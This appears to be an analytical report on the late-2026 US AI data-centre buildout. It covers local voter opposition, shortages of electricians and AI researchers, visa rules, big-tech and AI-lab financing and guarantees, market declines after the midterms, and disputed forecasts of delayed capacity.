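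In Marana, Arizona, residents submitted about 2,800 signatures against the rezoning of a 600-acre campus. The town clerk rejected the petitions because they lacked legal descriptions of the land. The group that collected the signatures then asked to withdraw them, but the clerk refused. A second residents' group sued to have the petitions accepted, while a company sued to have them withdrawn.

Developers delayed or cancelled more than 145 data-centre projects up to early August 2026, according to S&P Global figures in Head Topics' *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. Pew counted at least 1,500 projects in development in February, so the total is equal to about a tenth of that number. But the S&P figure combines delays and cancellations, and counts a small site the same as a gigawatt campus.

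The effect of local opposition is also hard to separate from other causes. A developer may abandon a project because of protests, because it cannot get electricity, or because it never found a tenant. In Wilmington, the deal had reportedly collapsed before voters overturned the rezoning, so it would be wrong to count the vote as the cause.

### Offers from politicians and companies

Governors-elect have begun to turn campaign promises into proposals. David Crowley of Wisconsin, a Democrat, first opposed a moratorium, then supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent. He also wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. After the election he said he was considering rules that would require developers to disclose their water and energy use, show community support for a project and protect other customers from its energy costs.

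Republicans have acted as well. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida signed a law in May that he said would protect ratepayers and natural resources. Days before the election, Trump asked AI companies to pay communities a "dividend" for accepting data centres and claimed, without giving evidence, that such payments made unpopular projects popular. After the election he threatened to penalise American companies that built data centres abroad. The charge for grid upgrades in December's permitting law addresses one complaint about bills but not capacity prices.

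Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants the new House to make AI regulation a priority and call AI companies' chief executives to testify.

Companies have made concessions too. Amazon promised cleaner backup generators and more information about its water use. Google said it would stop asking officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which had kept residents from learning about projects. Two days after the election, OpenAI published commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers for clear rules. Sam Burleigh, who helped found a group opposed to an Amazon-backed project in Pennsylvania, called the companies' efforts "propaganda".

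Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition warned that communities with moratoriums could lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies. The polls suggest that such offers will persuade only some opponents. Cash could offset a higher electricity bill, but people worried about water or noise would need a different design or site.

### The argument from competition with China

Supporters of data centres also argue that the country needs them to stay ahead of China. The America First Policy Institute makes this case, and the Justice Department cited national security in defending the turbines at Colossus 2.

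Annenberg's survey suggests that many Americans do not accept the first step of the argument. When respondents were asked how AI would affect American competition with China, negative answers exceeded positive ones by 38 percentage points. Some who answered negatively may have thought AI would help China more, and others may have worried that it would make the rivalry more dangerous. Either group would have little reason to accept a local data centre for the sake of competing with China.

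The survey did not test how hearing the argument affects people's answers. Pollsters could test this by presenting the argument to a random half of their sample and comparing the two halves' answers, as TrueDot did with its questions about voting.

A person may also accept the competitiveness argument and still worry about local effects. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, interviewed Eriech Tapia, a 30-year-old Republican from northern Virginia, where data centres line some roads. He said the data centres could help keep the United States competitive with other countries, but he was worried about how much electricity they used.

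## Construction workers and AI researchers

A data centre developer that has power, permits and local support can still face a shortage of construction workers, especially electricians, who take years to train. AI companies also compete for a much smaller group of researchers, many of whom grew up in China and need visas to work in the United States.

### Who builds a data centre

*The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, a SemiAnalysis report by Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), divides the construction of a 50 MW hall into four stages. The last column lists the typical trades.

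| Stage | Usual length | Main trades |
|---|---|---|
| Groundworks | 4–6 months | Equipment operators, concrete workers |
| Structure and shell | 2.5–4.5 months | Ironworkers, crane crews |
| Mechanical and electrical fit-out | 7–11 months | Electricians, pipefitters |
| Commissioning (testing) | 3–8 months | Electricians, control technicians |

Demand for workers peaks during the fit-out, which takes about 12,000 hours of on-site work per megawatt. The 50 MW hall would need 600,000 hours, with about 300 workers at the busiest time. Even if all 300 stayed for nine months, each would have to work 51 hours a week, so the estimate seems to assume a lot of overtime.

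Developers of large data center campuses build many halls at once. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needed more than 9,000 workers at its peak, and its developer, Crusoe, raised wages by 30 percent to attract them. Electricians work about 30 percent of the hours on a typical site, a share that Holbrook and colleagues expect to approach 40 percent by 2030.

Building a gas plant takes fewer people but different skills. At the peak of construction, a large combined-cycle plant employs about one construction worker for every two megawatts. Boilermakers install the parts that hold high-pressure steam, welders join pipes that must pass X-ray inspection, and millwrights align the turbines.

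The United States has 10,200 boilermakers, and about 800 a year leave the trade and must be replaced. An older edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook listed 13,700 and projected a 4 percent decline over ten years. If the two counts are comparable, the trade has already shrunk by about a quarter. Power plants that use piston engines don't need boilermakers, but installing the engines takes electricians and millwrights, so an on-site plant competes for workers with the data centre it will supply.

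### A gap of 288,000 workers

SemiAnalysis estimates that the United States will be 288,000 workers short in 2027. Its model estimates how many hours of work each state's planned data centres will require from each trade, then compares this with the workers that builders in that state could draw on. Because electricians travel, a boom in Texas reduces the number available in Ohio. The shortage of electricians is worst in those two states, whose governors-elect both want to pause new data centres.

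The published version of the model assumes that each gigawatt will keep requiring about the same amount of labour, without savings from factory assembly. If the 288,000 figure is based on the same assumption, it describes what would happen if builders did not adapt.

The estimate also looks high compared with SemiAnalysis's other figures. At 2,000 hours a year per worker, fitting out one gigawatt would take 6,000 people one year. The missing workers alone could fit out 48 GW in a year, more than twice what the firm expected the country to add in 2026. The model must include much other work, or many projects that will open after 2027.

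*Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, made a simpler estimate. It scaled up the 5,000 workers at the 1.2 GW Abilene site to 417,000 for 100 GW. That would be right only if all 100 GW were built at once. If the work were spread over five years and each campus took two years, about 40 GW would be under construction at any time, requiring 167,000 people. Using Abilene's peak workforce of 9,000 instead would raise that to 300,000. These figures are for all the workers needed, whereas SemiAnalysis's 288,000 is only the shortfall.

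Other published figures measure different things:

- Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, estimates that the whole construction industry needs 349,000 net new workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027, according to Construction Executive's *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds* (2026). Its model is based on past links between construction spending and employment.
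- CSIS's *Can the United States Meet Skilled Trade Labor Demand Through 2030?*, from a Washington research institute, puts the need at 140,000 workers in five groups of trades by 2030.
- The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of electricians to grow from 821,000 in 2025 to 896,900 in 2035. This is a forecast of employment, so it does not measure a shortage.

If 30 percent of the workers missing in SemiAnalysis's estimate are electricians, the country would be short 86,000 electricians in 2027, more than the growth the Bureau expects over the whole decade. The CSIS estimate implies a much milder shortage, although even CSIS thinks apprenticeships must grow 50 percent by 2030.

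Builders are having trouble finding workers now. The Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) found that 42 percent of firms had projects delayed by a lack of workers, compared with 29 percent that blamed late electrical equipment. Among firms with openings for electricians, 81 percent had difficulty filling them. Yet 37 percent of all firms had cut their staff by at least 5 percent in the past year. The shortage is therefore concentrated in certain trades and places, and workers laid off from other trades, such as carpentry, cannot fill jobs that require a licensed electrician.

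It is less clear how much the shortage has slowed AI data centres. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Oracle had delayed completion of some of OpenAI's data centres from 2027 to 2028, partly because of labour shortages. Oracle denied the report. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast of capacity at the end of 2026 by only about 1 percent for hyperscalers' own sites and less than 5 percent for rented ones.

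### Higher pay and longer training

AI companies can afford to outbid other employers. The median electrician earned $63,190 in 2025, or about $30 an hour. Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* reports that data-centre jobs pay about 32 percent more than other construction work. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that an electrician on site costs about $63 an hour, including overtime and site premiums.

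At that rate, the 12,000 hours of work needed to fit out a megawatt cost about $760,000, or 2 percent of the $38 million that Epoch AI estimates for the buildings and servers. Doubling everyone's pay would add another 2 percent. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that idle chips lose $500,000 of value per megawatt each month, so the extra pay would pay for itself if it moved the opening up by about six weeks.

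At first, higher pay mostly draws electricians away from other projects. Under30CEO's *Construction Labor Shortage Deepens as Data Centers Outbid Locals* summarises a CNBC report from Abilene in which a local electrician said one firm had lost 42 workers in a day. Homebuilders there said their projects were taking longer and costing more. The AI industry can get its workers this way, but this leaves other builders with much of the shortage, which could add to local opposition.

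An electrician's apprenticeship lasts four or five years, so someone who starts in December 2026 will qualify at the end of 2030 at the earliest. Apprentices do about 2,000 hours of paid work a year, but they need qualified electricians to supervise them.

Companies are trying to shorten training. Meta offers a four-week course, according to Business Report's *The AI data center boom is sparking fierce competition for skilled labor*, while unions argue that a full apprenticeship produces more versatile workers. A short course can prepare people for repetitive tasks, but most states require electricians to hold a licence. Recruits may also hesitate to spend years learning a trade for a boom that could end, since finished data centres employ few people.

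In AGC's survey, 83 percent of firms had lost some new field employees within 90 days. Boyd Worsham, head of the training organisation that helped run the survey, said in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (2026) that companies were putting beginners on the country's biggest projects and that they were "going to be overwhelmed".

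### Building in factories

Builders can also reduce on-site work by having equipment assembled in factories. In a conventional data centre, electricians install switchgear, batteries and cables one piece at a time. In a factory, workers mount the same equipment on a steel frame or inside a finished room, wire it and test it. After delivery, a smaller crew connects the unit on site.

Bontigui and colleagues estimate that moving the whole mechanical and electrical fit-out into factories cuts on-site work from 12,000 to 4,500 hours per megawatt, or about 63 percent, and cuts licensed electricians' hours by 85 percent. These savings apply only to the fit-out. Much of the work moves to factories, which get more done per hour and can be located where workers are easier to find.

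Building parts of a data center in a factory shortens construction by about 36 percent, or eight months, compared with building everything on site. Factory workers can assemble the power rooms while another crew prepares the ground. Amazon's version, called Project Houdini, cuts the time needed to install a data hall's interior from as much as 15 weeks to two or three.

Some work still has to happen on site. Crews must level the ground and pour foundations, which takes about five months. Electricians must also test the whole system after it arrives, because the grid connection, generators and batteries are first connected there. Testing takes three to eight months. Some developers who promise very fast construction have shortened the tests, which raises the risk of later failures.

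Transport and factory space also limit the method. A load wider than about 16 feet can need a bridge review in every state it crosses, and each review takes one to three weeks. Vertiv, a large supplier, takes more than a year to deliver its modular systems. Some operators and contractors say the units have been unreliable, and on-site repairs can use up the time saved.

Growth in construction could outweigh the labor savings from factory assembly. SemiAnalysis expects capacity additions to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. If every fit-out were conventional in 2026 and factory-built in 2030, total hours on site would still rise by half, while licensed electricians' hours would fall by 40 percent. Factory assembly could greatly relieve the shortage of electricians, but only if it spreads quickly. SemiAnalysis expects it to account for just over 30 percent of operating capacity by the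 end of 2028.

### Immigration enforcement at building sites

About 34 percent of construction trade workers were born abroad, roughly double the share in the whole workforce, according to The Bond Buyer. Many are in the country legally, but rumours of a raid can keep workers away from job sites whatever their status.

In AGC's 2026 survey, 29 percent of firms said immigration enforcement had affected them in the previous six months. Sixteen percent said their subcontractors had lost workers, 12 percent said workers had left or failed to appear because of actual or rumoured enforcement, and only 6 percent had a visit from agents. The overall share was about the same as in 2025, when AGC's *Construction Workforce Shortages Are Leading Cause Of Project Delays* (2025) reported nearly one-third.

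Figures for individual states deserve more caution. The 2025 survey found that enforcement had affected 75 percent of firms in Georgia, a leading state for data centres. But the 2026 survey had only about six respondents there, and if the earlier sample was similarly small, a few firms could have produced that result.

None of these surveys covers data-centre sites separately. Construction Owners reports that for contractors on data centres and other very large projects, raids are a smaller problem than finding qualified workers. Enforcement probably worsens the shortage slightly, especially in concrete and general labour, but it does not explain why electricians are scarce.

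### Where AI researchers come from

The United States depends even more on foreigners for AI research. The think tank MacroPolo traced researchers who published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. It counted researchers as coming from the country where they earned their first degree. By that measure, 47 percent came from China and 18 percent from the United States, but 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China.

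At American institutions, slightly more researchers had an undergraduate degree from China (38 percent) than from the United States (37 percent). The American lead over China as a place to work had narrowed since 2019, when 59 percent of the conference's leading researchers worked in the United States and 11 percent in China. These figures predate the boom that followed ChatGPT and leave out company researchers who no longer publish.

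Most established Chinese researchers have stayed in the United States. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment study followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions. The finding is weaker evidence about today's students, who have better options in China. A Hoover Institution study of the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that more than half of its researchers had never studied or worked outside China.

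### Visa rules since 2025

In May 2025 the State Department said it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in sensitive fields. Three months later, Trump said the United States would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. A student deciding where to do a five-year doctorate could reasonably worry about such reversals.

That September, Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new applications to bring workers from abroad on H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers. The order was to last a year unless he extended it. Officials exempted most students already in the country who wanted to switch to an H-1B. A leading AI company can easily pay $100,000 for a researcher, but a university or a small start-up may not be able to.

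A separate rule changed the H-1B lottery in early 2026 to favour better-paid applicants. This should help AI companies, which pay well, at the expense of other employers. The larger risk to AI companies is that fewer talented students will come to the United States, and the effect on their research staff would take years to appear.

### Which shortage matters first

AI systems that write code and run experiments let each researcher do more, so companies may need fewer people for routine work. They will probably need people for longer to choose research questions and judge the results. But automated research uses a lot of compute. If AI takes over more of the work, progress will depend less on hiring researchers and more on opening data centres, which makes electricians more important.

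A shortage of construction workers is likely to slow American AI sooner than a shortage of researchers. Builders already report delays, and the shortage of electricians could become serious in 2027. Most of the researchers the industry relies on are already in the country.

Money can do more to relieve a shortage of construction workers than a shortage of AI researchers. Higher pay brings electricians from other projects within weeks, prefabrication in factories reduces the hours of labor needed, and new apprentices qualify in four or five years. Higher pay can also draw a researcher from a rival AI company, but that doesn't increase the national total. Training a new researcher takes about a decade from the start of university, and no amount of company spending can assure foreign students that the visa rules will stay the same.

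## Money for data centres

Higher wages, private power plants and early orders for turbines all depend on AI companies being able to keep paying for them. A year ago, the largest could cover their construction from the cash their businesses produced. In the third quarter of 2026, three of the four biggest builders spent more on construction than their businesses produced in cash, and had to find the rest elsewhere.

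### What the four largest builders spend

Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) in 2025. After reporting first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, according to the Financial Times. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the later revisions. The table is in billions of dollars. Its third-quarter figure for Microsoft comes from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.

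| Company | 2026 plan, in January | 2026 plan, in October | Spent in the third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 | 45.2 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 | 210 |

These totals are worldwide and include spending on ordinary computing and on things unrelated to computers. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion total.

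Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October because construction delays made other companies late in delivering capacity to it, so the cut is no sign that Microsoft was short of money. It was the only one of the four companies with positive free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, in the third quarter. The four companies' combined free cash flow over the previous 12 months fell to $62 billion, from $209 billion a year earlier.

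Forecasts of capital expenditure in 2027 range from $935 billion to $1,163 billion. The lower figure is the brokerage JM Financial's forecast for the four companies, cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026). The higher figure is the top of Bank of America's estimate for the largest cloud companies. At that level, the bank expects them to spend $163 billion more than they bring in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). SpaceX plans to raise its capital expenditure from $88 billion to $278 billion.

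### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and owe

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it listed its shares in November 2026. OpenAI had filed only a confidential prospectus by mid-2026, so its figures are harder to check.

| Company and period | Revenue | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts, which American listing rules require auditors to check |
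| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Company accounts, unaudited |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Company accounts, unaudited |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | More than $20 billion a year | Statement by its finance chief |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Near $70 billion a year | Unnamed sources quoted by Axios |

The OpenAI figures are yearly rates calculated from recent sales. Anthropic's third-quarter sales come to $68 billion a year on the same basis, so the two companies may be about the same size.

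Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion over nine months, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Most of that was an accounting charge, recorded because the convertible notes it had sold to investors had risen in value. Its operating loss was about $1.3 billion. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had rented $5 billion of compute at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts.

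Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Spread evenly over 20 years, they would cost $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, though the actual payments may well be uneven. At the end of September, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It can therefore pay for several years of expansion, but it cannot meet the whole commitment unless its revenue keeps growing.

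Anthropic's revenue growth is slowing. Quarterly revenue rose 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third, and price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter sales. Before the accounts came out, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that Anthropic would need $345 to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion. That revenue would be five to seven times the annualized third-quarter figure.

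OpenAI's plans are on a similar scale. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) describes talks in July about $250 billion of guarantees and $350 billion of chip financing for a 10 GW campus in Ohio. Together these exceed eight years of OpenAI's reported revenue.

### From cash to guarantees

When a company builds a data centre with its own cash, its shareholders bear the loss if the project fails. When cash runs short, large companies sell bonds. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion in bonds in the first nine months of 2026. They have to repay these bonds from their other business if a data centre earns nothing, so investors accept fairly low interest.

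With a lease, another company builds the data centre and borrows most of the cost, and the future tenant promises to pay rent. Meta is putting up 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, and other investors and lenders have to provide the remaining $33 billion. Meta will start renting the projects in 2028 and 2029. Anthropic has taken a 20-year lease on about 401 MW in Kentucky from the developer TeraWulf.

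Some tenants have much weaker obligations. SpaceX rents capacity at two data-centre clusters to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The contract would bring SpaceX $15 billion a year, but because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, SpaceX can count on only about three months' rent.

Much of the lending for leased sites comes from private credit, in which investment funds lend directly instead of buying bonds on a public market. Two such lenders, Apollo and Blackstone, arranged a loan secured on chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes their plan for a separate company to borrow about $36 billion, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The debt came in layers, with the safest repaid first. The finished deal has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, guarantees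 $29 billion of it.

Nvidia, too, had given guarantees of up to $118 billion by late October, mostly for the Ohio campus, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* gives a larger figure, but most of that $530 billion is Nvidia's own promises to buy memory, manufacturing capacity and other supplies.

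A chip supplier's guarantee lets a weaker company borrow at a lower rate and buy more of the supplier's chips. But if AI companies run short of money, a supplier such as Nvidia could lose sales and have to pay on its guarantees at the same time. The European Central Bank has warned that such circular links make AI debt harder to assess, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026).

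### When a tenant stops paying

Nvidia's Ohio guarantees cover nine buildings, up to a total of $105 billion. They guarantee the value of the buildings, as Dina (2026) explains in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, although some reports describe them as guarantees of OpenAI's rent.

Suppose a building costs $10 billion, with $2 billion from its owner and $8 billion from lenders, and a supplier guarantees that it will be worth at least $6 billion. If the tenant defaults and the building sells for $5 billion, the supplier pays the missing $1 billion. The lenders recover $6 billion and lose $2 billion, and the owner loses its whole investment.

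Without Nvidia's guarantee, the lenders would lose $3 billion, and each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready for service. Perera (2026), in *Who Pays First*, finds from the signed contract for the first building that Nvidia expects the first guarantee to begin in its financial year starting January 31, 2028. Even then, Nvidia makes its main payment only if the tenant defaults and does not fix the default when given the chance, and Nvidia may first check the claim and choose a remedy.

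The contract also lets a landlord sell a building and keep the right to Nvidia's payment. In the example, the $1 billion would then go to the seller, and the new owner and its lenders would take the loss. No filing shows that a landlord has done this.

Delays in power supply and permits can become financial problems. 洪 reports in *AI央行CEO回任* that Colette Kress, who ran Nvidia while it had no permanent chief executive, told analysts that the company's guarantees stop applying if a data centre is delayed or has construction problems. Lenders are least protected when a site cannot get electricity.

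### What one gigawatt must earn

A simple test shows how much revenue a data centre needs:

*Yearly revenue needed = yearly repayment of the cost + running costs.*

With an interest rate *r* and a chip life of *n* years, the yearly repayment is:

*Cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)<sup>−n</sup>).*

The test uses four assumptions:

- One gigawatt of IT capacity costs $38 billion, as Epoch AI estimates, or $60 billion, which is the Ohio financing divided by 10 GW.
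- The owner repays everything, including the buildings, over the life of the chips. Alphabet assumes six years for its servers, and four years is a harsher case.
- Electricity, staff and repairs cost $1.5 billion a year, a round figure chosen for this example.
- The data centre is fully rented from the first day, and the owner pays no tax.

The results are in billions of dollars a year.

| Cost per GW | Life of the chips | No interest | 8 percent interest | 18 percent interest |
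|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 6 years | 7.8 | 9.7 | 12.4 |
| 38 | 4 years | 11.0 | 13.0 | 15.6 |
| 60 | 6 years | 11.5 | 14.5 | 18.7 |
| 60 | 4 years | 16.5 | 19.6 | 23.8 |

Microsoft's contract with Nebius pays $11.6 billion per gigawatt a year. That is enough to cover a cost of $38 billion at 8 percent interest if the chips last six years, but not at 18 percent. It is also too little to cover the Ohio cost, and if the chips last only four years, it falls short even without interest.

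The test is a little too strict about buildings, which last much longer than chips. If the owner repays the $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works over 20 years, the $9.7 billion figure falls to $8.3 billion. The test is too lenient about the Ohio campus if the 10 GW is total site power, because a gigawatt of IT capacity would cost more than $60 billion.

The 21 GW of new US capacity that SemiAnalysis expected in 2026 would need about $200 billion a year at $9.7 billion per gigawatt, if all of it is IT capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in about $138 billion a year at their latest rates, but that revenue also has to cover their research, staff and existing data centres. Advertising, business software and other cloud customers can pay for part of the new capacity. Adding cloud companies' total revenue to the AI developers' would count some money twice, since Anthropic's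 payments to Google are also Google's revenue.

### The markets since the midterms

AI shares had begun falling before the election. The Nasdaq Composite peaked on October 6, and Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value on October 29 after its advertising growth slowed, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026).

The voters' verdict on data centres made matters worse. On November 5, two days after the midterms, the Nasdaq 100 was heading for a loss of more than $2 trillion. Nvidia fell 9 percent, and CoreWeave, a neocloud (a smaller company that rents out AI computing capacity), fell 12 percent. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30 percent of the American capacity due in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

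Later in the month Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, which then rehired him. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 in an offering that raised $91 billion, part of which went to existing shareholders who were also selling. The next day the Nasdaq fell 5.3 percent and lost the last of its gains for the year. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reported that on November 25 Anthropic traded as low as $73.85, 11 percent below its offer price of $83, and the Nasdaq-100 briefly stood 20 percent below its October record. New tariff proposals and rising inflation also contributed to that day's declines.

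Bond prices affect construction more directly than share prices do. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 reached almost 18 percent, and the cost of insuring the debts of Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave against default hit records, according to Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. A new site that CoreWeave financed at that yield would fall in the last column of the table above.

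### Whether money will run out before power

JM Financial argues that the fall has little to do with earnings, which are still rising. It blames higher interest rates, political resistance to construction and the poor quality of some financing. It compares the boom with the telecoms bust of 1999–2001, when suppliers had lent to customers who failed once outside investors stopped funding them. The brokerage sees OpenAI's November funding round, which was smaller and at a lower valuation than expected, as a first sign of similar pressure.

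SemiAnalysis expects spending on AI chips to fall 28 percent in 2028 as growth in AI developers' revenue slows, according to the column that reported Kress's remarks. This is hard to reconcile with the firm's June forecast that 84 GW would be added in 2030, unless chips become much cheaper or SemiAnalysis has since lowered that forecast. Google has reportedly cut its 2027 order for one series of AI chips by 20 percent.

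The evidence of demand is strong, however. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, up 110 percent from a year earlier. Microsoft's Azure cloud business grew 48 percent, and Google's cloud sales more than doubled. Nicholas Mersch of Purpose Investments argues in Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) that customers are using the capacity companies build, unlike in the dot-com era. The price Anthropic paid for short-term compute supports his argument, since a company would be unlikely to pay so much extra if spare capacity were easy to find.

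Nvidia's sales are weaker evidence than they look, because the company helps finance some of its customers, and customers owed it $81 billion in late October. Today's demand also doesn't show that revenue will grow fast enough to pay for data centres that open in 2028.

Power and construction still limit the four largest companies more than money does. These companies can borrow, and they expect to spend more in 2027. Neoclouds and independent developers may already be short of money, and they are building many of the sites that AI companies hope to rent. If they stop building, the largest companies could take over some of their land, turbines and grid connections, so the country would lose less than the full planned capacity of the failed projects.

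### Chinese spending

Chinese companies spend far less than the four American companies. The table compares announced or reported Chinese figures with what the American companies spent, or planned to spend, in the same year. Alibaba's plan covers three years, so the table shows a yearly average. The state's share comes from a June 2025 Bank of America forecast.

| Spender | Year | Amount in dollars | Share of the four American companies' spending |
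|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 2024 | 11 billion | 4 percent |
| Alibaba | 2025 | 18 billion | 4 percent |
| Chinese state | 2025 | Up to 56 billion | 14 percent |
| ByteDance | 2026 | 23 billion | 3 percent |

If Tencent and Alibaba were still spending at these rates in 2026, the three companies would together spend $52 billion, or 7 percent of the American total. They may well have raised their budgets since. Bank of America put all Chinese AI investment in 2025 at $84 to $98 billion, between a fifth and a quarter of what the four American companies spent. The state can keep investing when private investors lose confidence, but officials may also pay for data centres that few customers want.

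Huawei's chips do less computing per watt, which reduces the savings from cheap construction. A Chinese company that paid half the American price for land, buildings and utility works would save $6 billion per gigawatt, or 16 percent of Epoch AI's total. But it would need about 2.5 GW of sites like Horinger to match a gigawatt at Colossus 2. Land, buildings and utility works for those sites would cost $15 billion even at half price, compared with $12 billion for one gigawatt at the American price.

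Export controls also prevent Chinese companies from spending freely on the best chips, but do not stop them from renting computing power abroad.

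## How much planned capacity is finished on time

A shortage of power, permits, workers or money can delay a data centre. In April 2026, news outlets reported that about half of the American data centres due to open that year faced delay or cancellation. The claim came from an April 1 Bloomberg story that relied on Sightline Climate, a firm that tracks energy projects. Sightline's own forecast was milder and covered the whole world.

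### What Sightline counted

*Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) presented Sightline's forecast in February. The firm was tracking 777 data centres of more than 50 MW announced since 2024. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW of capacity, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW of that was under construction, and the other 11 GW showed no visible progress, although data centres usually take 12 to 18 months to build. Wang noted that 26 percent of expected capacity was delayed in 2025 and thought it "wouldn't be surprising" if 30 to 50 percent was delayed in 2026.

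That range was a judgement based on the previous year. The construction figures alone pointed to a worse outcome, since 11 GW is 69 percent of 16 GW. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world’s data centers may be delayed* (2026) also reports that a quarter of the 140 projects had not disclosed how they would get power.

Reports of the forecast differ partly because they quote different ends of the range. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, gave the share as about one-third, while the best-known headlines used one-half. Bloomberg also narrowed the count to the United States, where Sightline expected 12 GW in 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open*, reported that a third of that, or 4 GW, was under construction, but SemiAnalysis cited a Sightline figure of about 5 GW. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Half of planned US data center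 builds have been delayed or canceled*, presented the forecast as something that had already happened.

Capacity would grow rapidly even at the pessimistic end of Sightline's range. Nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, a record, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). If half of the planned 16 GW slipped, 8 GW would still open in 2026, a third more than the year before, and if 30 percent slipped, about 11 GW would open. Sightline expected 2026 to set a new record.

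### SemiAnalysis's objection

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argued in June, in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, that Sightline's list gave too much weight to big public announcements, often by inexperienced developers. They said these projects are the most likely to be delayed. SemiAnalysis, which checks individual sites through local filings and satellite images, counted more than 5 GW under construction for the two largest hyperscalers alone.

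Data City, a planned 5 GW campus in Texas, was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026. SemiAnalysis found no sign of construction in satellite images and little on the developer's website except a contact button. Another Texas developer, Cloudburst, promised 50 MW in 2026 as the first phase of a 1.2 GW campus, but some public estimates counted the whole 1.2 GW as due that year. SemiAnalysis starts to take a project seriously once the project has at least two of land, a power source and permits.

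Serious projects run late too. The developer DataOne promised Nebius 100 MW in New Jersey by the end of 2025, but only about 25 MW was running in mid-December. The first 50 MW building took 10 or 11 months instead of four. Late deliveries accounted for two months of the delay, and installing the electrical and cooling equipment took much of the rest. The building still went up very quickly by industry standards, so the original date was probably unrealistic.

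SemiAnalysis had barely changed its 2026 forecast in six months, but that doesn't show the forecast is right. The firm claimed to have correctly predicted that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026, but in June the prediction could only be checked against CoreWeave's own guidance. SemiAnalysis has also revised its forecast for Project Jupiter in New Mexico, from first power in 2029 to full power in mid-2028. Its objection to Sightline's method is convincing, but outsiders cannot check most of SemiAnalysis's data.

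### Forecasts for 2030

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect additions to rise from "+21GW in 2026 to +84GW by 2030". The 84 GW must be a yearly figure, because a five-year total of 84 GW would leave only 63 GW for 2027 to 2030, or about 16 GW a year, and additions would fall after 2026.

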